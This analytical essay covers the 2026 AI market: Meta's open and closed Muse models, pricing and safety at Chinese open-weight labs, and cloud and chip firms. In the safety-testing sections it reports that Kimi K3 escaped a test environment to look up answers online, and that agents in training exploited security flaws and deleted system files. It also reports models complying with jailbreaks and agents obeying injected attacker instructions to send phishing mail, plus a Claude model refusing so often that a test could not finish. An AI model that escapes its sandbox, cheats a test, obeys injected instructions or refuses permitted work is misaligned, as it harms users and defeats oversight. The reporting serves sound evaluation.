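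### Reopening, one step behind

Meta returned to open weights on August 10, 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a family of models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it offered, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

The same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. His main argument for openness is that if a few companies or governments control superintelligence, they can dominate everyone else, but if everyone has it, people with competing interests keep one another in check. He also asks for several changes in American policy that would help open models. Nolan suggests more ordinary motives: Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, it wanted to reassure investors, and it could use openness to argue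 for political support.

Meta kept its promise in October, but only after it had launched a better model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Muse Wonder came out on October 12. Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on a pair of desktop computers. The license places some restrictions on commercial use, but many developers can use the model for free.

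*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed. Security is a more plausible reason here than it was in April. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testing company Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. But two months earlier Zuckerberg had argued that wide access to AI with strong hacking skills would make computer systems safer over time, and that withholding such skills was not the long-term answer. A temporary delay would be consistent with that argument, but Meta hasn't committed to opening Muse Wonder later.

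Meta says it gave the open model extra safety training because open weights carry risks of their own. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework. The full evaluation report was to follow, so the weights came out before outsiders could read the complete evidence. Meta has also given its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them, a check that a chief executive could otherwise skip to release a model sooner.

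Zuckerberg's approach to biological risk suits closed models better than open ones. He thinks labs should keep reducing the risk and adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Meta could respond that way with Muse Wonder, but not with copies of Muse Spark Open already on other people's computers.

The analyst Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, doubts that the pairing makes commercial sense. Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Muse Wonder through, and many of the buyers it needs will find the free model good enough. He concludes that Meta makes no money directly from either model. His objection is reasonable for sales to businesses, but it matters less if Meta mainly wants Muse Wonder for its own consumer products.

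### Spending at each stage

Meta's capital spending rose throughout these changes, and most of it now goes on data centers and their equipment. Meta reported spending about $39 billion in 2024. Newsday reported a forecast of $70–72 billion for 2025, and Forlini's figures imply a final total of about $72 billion. The later numbers come from Meta's July call and Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

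| Stage | Best model | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: first letter | Open (Llama 3.1) | $39 billion in the year |
| 2025: Llama 4, Scale AI, second letter | Open (Llama 4) | $72 billion in the year |
| April 2026 | Closed (Muse Spark) | Analysts expected about $126 billion for 2026 |
| August 2026: essay, Muse Glimmer | Closed, with a promise to open it | $31.1 billion in the second quarter |
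| October 2026 | Closed (Muse Wonder), with an older model open | $34.9 billion in the third quarter; $135–145 billion forecast for 2026 |

Meta's spending nearly doubled in 2025, when its best model was open, and is nearly doubling again in 2026, when its best model is closed. Whether Meta gives its models away is therefore a poor indicator of how hard it is competing.

Meta expects its spending to grow about as fast as the technology industry's. An S&P analyst whom Gerut cites expects infrastructure spending across the industry to rise 96%, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. The middle of Meta's forecast would be an increase of about 94%.

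These totals overstate what Meta is betting on frontier models, because it also uses the same chips for advertising. Meta uses language models to choose which posts and ads people see, and says this has increased clicks and sales. Zuckerberg told investors that other companies were offering to rent computing power from Meta for much more than it had cost. If Muse failed, Meta could put much of the capacity to other uses, though Li's warning suggests that this would not cover the whole loss.

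Meta's advertising business can fund only so much AI spending. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investment, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later, partly because of legal settlements. To keep funding AI, Meta plans to move money from its virtual reality division and create a new class of stock.

### Racing for users

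Meta's clearest advantage over the labs is distribution. About 3.6 billion people use at least one of its apps each day. Daily users of its Meta AI assistant rose by 60% after it added Muse Spark. Each week, more than a million businesses use its agents to answer customers or complete sales on WhatsApp and Messenger.

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can run errands and make purchases. Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in about six weeks. Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store, and OpenAI announced its own personal agents, Dots, before the end of the month. Forlini describes Dots as a response to Muse. If that is right, Meta pushed one of the leading firms to move faster by releasing a popular product, even though Meta had been behind on models.

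Ten million accounts is still a small number for Meta. The basic version is free, and better ones cost $20 or $100 a month. If every account holder paid $20 a month, Meta would earn $2.4 billion a year, less than 2% of what it plans to spend in 2026. In his essay, Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. Bidders would pay for scarce computing power rather than for a better model, which is roughly how a company would charge if models were a commodity.

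Part of Muse's value to Meta is the information it gathers about users' health, finances and plans, which makes them less likely to leave. Meta can release an older model openly without giving that information away.

Muse could also hurt Meta's advertising business, which pays for it. Wang told Cheeky Pint that his agent buys him tea every week from obscure farms in Taiwan and Japan. Someone who shops that way sees fewer ads on Instagram. Wallace (2026) raises this risk in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*. The risk would be greater if the agent belonged to OpenAI or Google, since Meta would lose the customer as well as the ad.

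This is a problem for the argument that a firm races less if it has a large business elsewhere. That argument assumes the firm keeps its other business whoever wins. If Meta would also lose its advertising business by losing the race for personal agents, then the size of that business is a reason to hurry.

Competition for users gives Meta some reason to make its agents safe because, as the essay points out, people won't hand over their private affairs to an agent they don't trust. Zuckerberg goes much further, arguing that once billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests will have been solved. But an agent aligned with its owner's interests could still harm other people. Zuckerberg relies on those people having their own agents, along with some legal and safety limits, to protect them.

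### Did Meta change its mind?

Zuckerberg's view of how fast AI companies copy one another has hardly changed. In 2024 he concluded from it that a company loses little by giving a model away. In his 2026 essay he again says that rivals absorb innovations within months, but he adds that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", because people want the most advanced model available or the best at a given price. Both conclusions can be right for different firms, since a short lead is worth little to a company with nothing to sell but a lot to one trying to win customers that month.

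The essay also describes how an AI could gain a nearly decisive advantage. Zuckerberg imagines an AI that improves itself until it gets 100 times as much out of each unit of computing power. If it started with 2% of the world's computing power, it would end up with about twice the effective power of everyone else combined. He infers that any lab that doesn't let its AI use substantial computing power to improve itself will fall behind.

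His solution is for Meta and others to build so much capacity that they can keep up while people still direct most of it. Suppose keeping up takes 2 gigawatts. A lab with 3 gigawatts would have to devote two-thirds of its capacity to self-improvement, but a lab with 5, roughly Meta's present scale, would need only 40%. Its rivals can reason the same way, though, and then keeping up takes more than 2 gigawatts, so the worry about losing control of AI gives labs another reason to build faster.

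Yet in October, Zuckerberg argued on Cheeky Pint that AI won't be winner-take-all. He has also rejected a coordinated slowdown among the labs. Forlini likens Meta to a weakest link whose refusal could mean no slowdown. That is probably too strong, because in Gan's model the risk falls even if only one lab slows down. But Meta's refusal shows that a company can doubt there will be a single winner and still be unwilling to slow down.

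Meta seems to have hedged more than changed its beliefs. Since at least 2024, it has expected rapid copying and had doubts about opening very capable models. It has also consistently wanted to avoid depending on another company's platform. In 2024, a free model that everyone improved seemed a good way to do that, while Wallace describes the current plan as owning everything. Meta's position has changed most. It now sells access and agents, and it has a model near the frontier to protect. The doubters of 2024 were right that Meta would become less open as it caught up, but their explanation alone implies that it would have stopped releasing open models, and it hasn't.

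## Makers of cheap open-weight models

Meta can give models away because advertising pays for them. The Chinese startups DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable business, and mainly sell access to models whose weights they also publish. Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models under the name Qwen, also earns money from online retail and cloud computing. Other Western makers include Mistral in France and Thinking Machines in the United States. Tunguz lists Thinking Machines' 975-billion-parameter model, Inkling, among a burst of open releases in July 2026. If thin margins leave no money for safety, the effect should be clearest at the startups.

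### How they keep costs down

Many of these models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion at a time, about 3%, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). The computation needed to produce a token depends mostly on the parameters in use, so a huge model can be as cheap to run as a much smaller one. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion to process input and 16 billion to generate output (The Next Web, *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*).

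DeepSeek has also reduced the memory that a model needs to store text it has already processed. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens take up less than a gigabyte. DeepSeek's first model, released in 2023, would have needed about 389 gigabytes. The reduction matters most for agents, which return to the same text repeatedly. An agent that returns to 100,000 tokens of code 50 times reads 5 million tokens. At DeepSeek's off-peak rates, that costs 75 cents if the model processes the code again each time and 1.5 cents if it uses the stored version.

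Another way to save money is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through 16 million exchanges. Assuming 2,000 tokens per answer and a price of $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $800,000, which is very little compared with what a frontier lab spends on research.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a model owes to distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on popular tests but was far behind in mathematics and hacking, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model would show the same pattern if its developer had concentrated on the popular tests. Moonshot itself credits design and training. Its *Kimi K3* reports that the model is about 2.5 times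 as efficient as Kimi K2, which would mean reaching the same ability with roughly 40% of the computing power.

Some American supporters of open models now defend distillation as legitimate. Whatever its legal status, distillation transfers a model's skills but not the request filters and misuse monitoring that the original developer runs around it.

### Earning money from a free model

Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to the model without paying to train it. The developer doesn't have to pay to serve every user, but it has to compete with companies selling the same model.

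Moonshot protects itself in two ways. It announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27, so for about eleven days it controlled who could sell the model. The license also places commercial obligations on larger companies that host K3 for others, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash on the day of its launch under the MIT license, which has no such conditions. DeepSeek therefore has to win customers by running the model more cheaply than other hosts, or by having the next model before they do. It can also raise money from investors, and has begun preparing to list its shares in Shanghai.

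### The price war since 2024

The Chinese price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek launched its V2 model at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Within weeks, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, undercut it, Alibaba cut the input price of one Qwen model by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that July that he had set the price slightly above cost and hadn't expected bigger companies to lose money matching it. In the Bertrand model, firms stop undercutting each other when the price reaches cost, but these bigger companies could sell below cost because they had other income, and they had a reason to because they wanted users.

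DeepSeek has both cut and raised its prices since launching V4 in April 2026. It first cut the price of cached input by 90% and offered V4 Pro at a 75% discount until the end of May, according to *How DeepSeek V4 Price Cuts Rewrite the Cost Model for AI Agents* (2026). In August it quadrupled its prices. In September it cut them by as much as 32% with V4.1-Flash, and shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 8% that day, according to Bloomberg's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026).

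DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells AI computing. In 2024, V2 cost slightly less for input and about half as much for output. Customers still get more for their money because the new model is far better. DeepSeek doubles both rates at busy times, which suggests it still lacks the capacity to serve everyone who wants its model.

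American labs have joined the price war. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. At peak times, V4.1-Flash costs more for input and the same for output.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap result, because some models use more tokens to do the same work. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. By the following spring, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests CAISI (2026) used to compare them. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

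### Low prices and the goal of AGI

A low price is weak evidence that a company expects models to become a commodity. In the same 2024 interview, Liang said DeepSeek's goal was AGI and attributed its low price to research on new model designs, which had reduced its costs. Such research also helps a company with few chips build more capable models, so it would make sense whether or not the company expected models to become a commodity. Liang did agree with people who expect commoditization that keeping a model closed gives its owner only a temporary advantage.

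Moonshot also competes on quality. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), K3 consistently ranked among the top three models in the results Moonshot published, and analysts had not expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027. The Decoder describes K3 as only slightly cheaper than its American rivals. Moonshot would have little reason to build such a large model and charge nearly as much as the leaders if it expected customers to choose on price alone.

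Some of these companies have also become more restrictive as their models improve, much as Meta did. In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. It says the model rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Alibaba rents out computing power and would benefit if everyone's models were cheap, so keeping its best one closed suggests that it expects customers to pay for quality. Moonshot has tightened its license, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under terms less permissive than the MIT license. Unlike these companies, DeepSeek has not become more restrictive.

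The startups therefore seem to be followers that still hope to win a decisive prize on a small budget, rather than sellers that have given up on it. In Gan's model, this position is dangerous because a lab that earns little from ordinary sales has less to lose by hurrying.

### What developers do before release

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It was more careful with GLM-5.3, which it announced on August 14 without releasing the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The weights came out on August 28, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given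 safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened it to more users. The company screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so anyone running the model on their own machines can leave out the other protections.

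In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI proposed rules for open-weight releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers test what a skilled attacker could make a model do by retraining it, and suspend the release if the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical biological work, but DeepSeek and Moonshot already offered open models that did about as well.

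DeepSeek submitted its R1 model to peer review, which Tse and colleagues count as good practice, but the paper came out eight months after the weights. In the technical report on V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek disclosed that agents had sometimes exploited newly published security flaws or deleted important system files in their test environments during training. This disclosure is useful to buyers, but it doesn't show that the problem is under control.

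### What independent testers found

CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When requests used a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey an attacker's instructions to abandon the user's task. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

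CAISI is not neutral. The Commerce Secretary presented its results as proof that "American AI dominates". But testers at nonprofits and in the British government have also found weak safeguards in Chinese open-weight models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 hacking tasks that the British government's AI Security Institute set in 2026. V4 Pro refused a few, but complied when the testers asked again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

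UK AISI also measured how much attacks would cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Low prices therefore add to the danger even if the cheaper model is no more capable.

The UK and US governments tested Kimi K3 together before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's code into attacks, and from a simulated break-in to a company network. The figures for the best American models come from tests with the safeguards switched off.

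| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws that gave full control of the target | Average steps completed in the break-in (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | – | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |

K3 was well behind, but it completed the whole break-in in one of ten attempts, on a network without active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers published their findings on July 23, and Moonshot released the weights as promised. Three weeks later, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 matches the governments' own, so its GLM-5.3 score is probably comparable to theirs.

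These results fit the prediction that price competition leaves no money for safeguards, but they don't prove it. Graham Webster of Stanford points out that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Developers may be spending on the controls their government requires and neglecting others. In that case, a legal requirement could improve safeguards even in a price war.

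Downloads of DeepSeek's models grew nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the CAISI evaluation, even though the models had a hijacking risk that could hurt users directly. Few of those users would have known about the risk, because CAISI had not yet published it.

### Why a release cannot be undone

The owner of a closed model can ban a user, fix a filter or withdraw the model, and can still publish the weights later. An owner who publishes them gives up all these controls at once and can't reverse the decision.

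The safeguards built into a model's weights are easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have done it themselves. The largest models still require expensive hardware, which limits how many people can run or retrain them, but this is less of an obstacle for governments and organized criminals.

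A developer can judge the danger of an open release by whether it adds much to what people can already download. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models supports this kind of reasoning. But if developers keep reasoning this way, they can justify almost any release, because each one becomes part of what is already available when the next developer makes the comparison. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up.

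### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model is the best evidence that some makers of cheap models will give up capability for safety. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed hacking material from the training data. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company's stated aim was to avoid publishing a model better at hacking than any that already existed.

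According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that its model's hacking ability kept rising as training continued. It traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. On each task, the model received the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81.0%. The earlier K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, as The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and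 says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports.

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the released model, K3.1 Pro, still scored 47.7 points higher than K3 on hacking, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point gain it would have made without the removal. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download, scored 85.7%, compared with 81.0% for K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro therefore added less to the danger than its score suggests, though removing more data might have reduced the danger further.

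Moonshot set its limit relative to other models, saying that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The limit rises whenever a closed lab releases a stronger model. It would have to be much lower to prevent open models from becoming highly capable at hacking. Outsiders can't check the comparison because the test is Moonshot's own.

The effects of filtering should last longer than those of refusal training, since a user cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data strongly resisted attempts to restore dangerous abilities. But those studies filtered the data from the start, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3 and filtered later stages of training. Moonshot's published comparison also covers only the model as released, and an attacker could try training it further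 on the kind of security tasks that Moonshot removed.

Moonshot seems to have given up little by taking this precaution. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, so the company kept most of what its customers pay for. Moonshot also had reasons for the precaution that were unrelated to competition. In July, the White House had accused it of using banned chips. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up answers online, and a week before the launch China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. The episode shows that a developer of cheap models can take a precaution that loses it few sales, but not that one would give up a skill that customers want.

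### Whether outsiders can repair an open model

The main safety argument for openness is that many people can inspect a model and fix its faults. Some evidence supports this. UK AISI uses open weights for safety research that requires access to a model's internal workings. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach involving OpenAI. Closed models have serious faults too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on almost any request.

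However, outsiders can only partly inspect an open-weight model. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay stresses that open weights are not the same as open source. Outsiders can run and modify the model but may not know what data it was trained on, so they may find a fault without finding its cause.

Repair works best for faults that harm the user. A company worried about agent hijacking can add its own defenses, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that screens text and images. But the company has to know about the problem and fix it itself, and Tse and colleagues note that even harmless retraining can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

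The argument fails for deliberate misuse, because a criminal won't install the repair. Openness may still help the victims if they can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. Moonshot makes this case, citing old software that nobody checks, but it has made K3.1 Pro less useful for that work by filtering its training data. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks attackers will usually be faster, because hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their methods in a week.

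## Cloud and chip companies that sell access to every model

Anyone who downloads one of DeepSeek's free models has to buy or rent chips to run it, so the companies that supply computing power earn money whichever model the customer picks. In Spolsky's terms, models are a complement to computing power. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors on a July call that demand was growing "no matter what model is chosen" (Microsoft, 2026).

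### When cheap models help a cloud company

How much a cloud company gains from cheap models depends on why they are cheap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task costs the customer $1, of which 40 cents pays the cloud company for computing and 60 cents is the lab's margin. If competition removes the margin, the price falls to 40 cents. If customers then run three times as many tasks, the cloud company's revenue triples. When prices fall this way, any increase in use leaves the cloud company better off.

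The price can also fall because the model needs less computing. If a model does the task with a tenth of the computing, the cloud company takes in 4 cents instead of 40, so use has to grow more than tenfold before the company gains. Gundlach and colleagues attribute less than half of the fall in prices to competition, so cloud companies depend heavily on customers finding more work for AI.

Hood said in July that customers wanted more computing power than Microsoft could supply, and that the company quickly sold the extra capacity when its engineers got more out of existing chips. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the September quarter, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026).

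While demand exceeds supply, a cloud company can win business without having the best model if it has chips, power and buildings ready before its rivals do. Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity between April and June and expects to roughly double its total capacity in two years. In its largest regions, it has nearly halved the time between a new chip's delivery and its first use.

### Catalogs and routing

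Microsoft offers more than 11,000 models through Foundry, its service for building AI applications. They include models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, as well as Microsoft's own MAI models. The number of customers building with models from more than one provider grew fivefold in the first seven months of 2026, though Microsoft didn't give the starting number. Amazon sells models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others through its Bedrock catalog, alongside its own Nova models. One Bedrock feature sends each request to either a larger or a smaller model from the same maker, based on a prediction of how well the smaller one will answer.

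In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), explains this kind of routing with reasoning borrowed from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that a buyer should keep searching for a better price only while the next search is likely to save more than it costs. Similarly, a company should pay for a better model only while the improvement is worth more than the extra price. Nadella recommends that a small, fast program classify each request, send routine work to cheap models and save frontier models for difficult cases.

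Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per task, a cheap one costs 10 cents, and 90 of every 100 tasks are routine. Sending all 100 tasks to the frontier model costs $100. Sending the routine ones to the cheap model instead lowers the total to $19, and the frontier lab's sales fall from $100 to $10.

Nadella's example is a system that processes trade claims for the consumer goods company Unilever. The team started with a frontier model, which helped Unilever find out what it needed, and then built a benchmark and collected records of the system's work. It later replaced the frontier model with open-weight models, tuned to do about as well on the benchmark at a fraction of the cost.

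Routing may also reduce the premium for difficult tasks. GitHub Copilot Fusion, a Microsoft programming product, combines several models. Nadella reports that it topped an independent index of coding agents in late November and cost much less than comparable systems. He doesn't say how much of the work still goes to frontier models, so it is hard to tell how much income the labs lose.

### How far to trust Nadella's forecast

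Nadella said on the July call, while describing how Microsoft builds its products, that "every model is substitutable". The instructions, memory and tools sit in separate software, known as a harness, so engineers can replace the model without rebuilding the rest. His statement doesn't mean that every replacement would do the work equally well.

He went further on the podcast 20VC in October, predicting a brutal price war among models, according to *微软CEO：微软也在混用廉价模型*, a Chinese report by 鲍. He said most everyday business use would become a commodity, but expected the most advanced models to keep a market of their own in work such as scientific research. That division between routine and difficult work agrees with the sales data from Ramp and Vercel. He also said Microsoft's Copilot assistant already used many cheap models, some closed and some open.

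Microsoft benefits if customers believe this forecast, because a company that wants to switch freely between models has more reason to buy Microsoft's catalog and harness. But in June Nadella warned against a world in which companies lose their value to "a few models that eat everything they see", according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. He would have little reason to worry about that if he were certain that models were becoming interchangeable. In November he called himself "AGI-pilled", at least about how AI might change the economy and politics, according to Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026).

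Microsoft has invested both for a future in which models become a commodity and for one in which they don't. It owns part of OpenAI, and its stake in Anthropic produced a gain of $3.2 billion between April and June. It is also building its own models. Microsoft says one of them matches GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks for much less money, and another, working inside a Microsoft security harness, outperforms Anthropic's much larger Mythos at half the cost. The harness may explain some of the second result. If these models are good enough, Microsoft can keep money it would otherwise pay a lab.

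Amazon and Google hedge similarly with their stakes in Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic at the frontier through its Gemini models, so it is hard to tell from its spending which outcome it expects.

Customers can also switch only to models they are allowed to buy. Tunguz, who argued in October that models may have become a commodity, has since described labs choosing who can buy their most advanced models. Anthropic offers its strongest model, Mythos 5, only to approved partners, and a US export order made the related model Fable unavailable outside the United States for three weeks. Tunguz now thinks access is scarcer than low prices. A catalog of 11,000 models is much less useful to a company that needs one of the few it doesn't include.

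### Why Nvidia pays for open models

Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are among its largest customers, are becoming competitors by designing their own AI chips. Microsoft says its Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest of the other hardware in its data centers. If most AI work ended up running on a few labs' models in those companies' data centers, Nvidia could lose a large part of its sales. Open-weight models give many other companies a reason to buy chips.

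Tunguz interprets Nvidia's spending on open models as a defense against its cloud customers. The largest item is $26 billion over five years to develop open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron models, and the infrastructure they need. Tunguz attributes this figure to a March 2026 Wired article based on regulatory filings and confirmation from executives. Tunguz also lists $13 billion for Hugging Face and $7 billion for the model developer Poolside, but names no source for either, so those figures are much less certain.

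Spread evenly over five years, $26 billion comes to $5.2 billion a year. That is about a quarter of the annual rate at which Anthropic spent money on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026. Nvidia doesn't need to recover the money by selling access to the models, so it could afford safety tests that a startup in a price war could not. But it also earns the same from a chip regardless of how careful the buyer is.

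### Spending on data centers

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, expect to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, mostly in data centers (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion and Meta at most $145 billion, which leaves more than $385 billion for Amazon and Alphabet.

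Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast from $190 billion earlier in the year to about $175 billion, but most of the reduction comes from an accounting change. The company now assumes that its data centers will last 25 years instead of 15, so it classifies more of its leases in a way that keeps them out of capital spending. This did not change the plans behind the forecast. Huamani (2026) reports in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* that about $25 billion of the original figure came from higher component prices, so that portion bought no additional computing power.

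Microsoft also has financial ties to the labs that rent its data centers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, however little it uses. Microsoft owns shares in Anthropic and counts any rise in their value as income. If Anthropic failed, Microsoft would lose both a large customer and an investment.

Microsoft could probably survive that. Nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier labs, and between April and June it had $19.6 billion left after paying for its investments. Its future sales depend more on the labs. The value of its signed but unfulfilled contracts grew 84% in a year, to $678 billion, but only 25% excluding OpenAI.

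### The cost of an idle chip

Nadella told investors in July that people in the industry were all reading about 1873, the year an American railroad boom collapsed. Like a railroad, a data center incurs most of its cost before it has a customer. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, lasts five years and uses 15 cents of electricity an hour. The purchase alone costs the owner about 91 cents an hour, whether or not anyone uses the chip. If customers become scarce, renting the chip out for 50 cents an hour is better for the owner than leaving it idle.

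Security checks on new customers also cost cloud companies more when chips are idle. If a new customer would spend $1 million a month, a two-week check on that customer costs the company nearly $500,000 in lost rent while the chips sit unused. When other customers are waiting, the check costs almost nothing, because someone else uses the chips in the meantime. Cloud companies can therefore be selective more easily now than they could after building too much capacity, when it would be hardest.

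In June, Nadella said Microsoft had declined to sell raw computing power to a number of new AI labs during the shortage, although this would have been an easy way to raise revenue, according to 卜 in *微软CEO深度访谈*. Microsoft preferred to keep the capacity for its broader cloud business and its own products and research. Its reasons were commercial, but its decision shows that a cloud company can refuse business when it has enough customers.

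Hood thinks Microsoft could adjust to a fall in demand. About two-thirds of its capital spending goes on chips and other short-lived equipment, which it can stop ordering fairly quickly. Stopping orders would limit future waste, but the chips already in its data centers would keep losing value, and Microsoft would have a few years at most to earn back their cost.

Microsoft also has a growing financial interest in customers using agents heavily. In mid-2026 it began charging for use, on top of a per-employee fee, for several of its AI products. It has introduced agents that work for long periods without supervision, including one that is always on. Nadella warned in November that agents were becoming more capable but less reliable, according to *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (AGI 2050, 2026). A company paid by the token earns more as customers give agents more work, even if the agents aren't yet reliable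 enough to do it.

### How the building affects the frontier labs

The same construction helps labs train more powerful models. In November 2025, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft tries to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. Such growth weakens the effect of any lab's decision to slow down. In Gan's model, even a large cut in research causes only a modest delay, because computing power keeps growing. Faster construction would shorten that delay.

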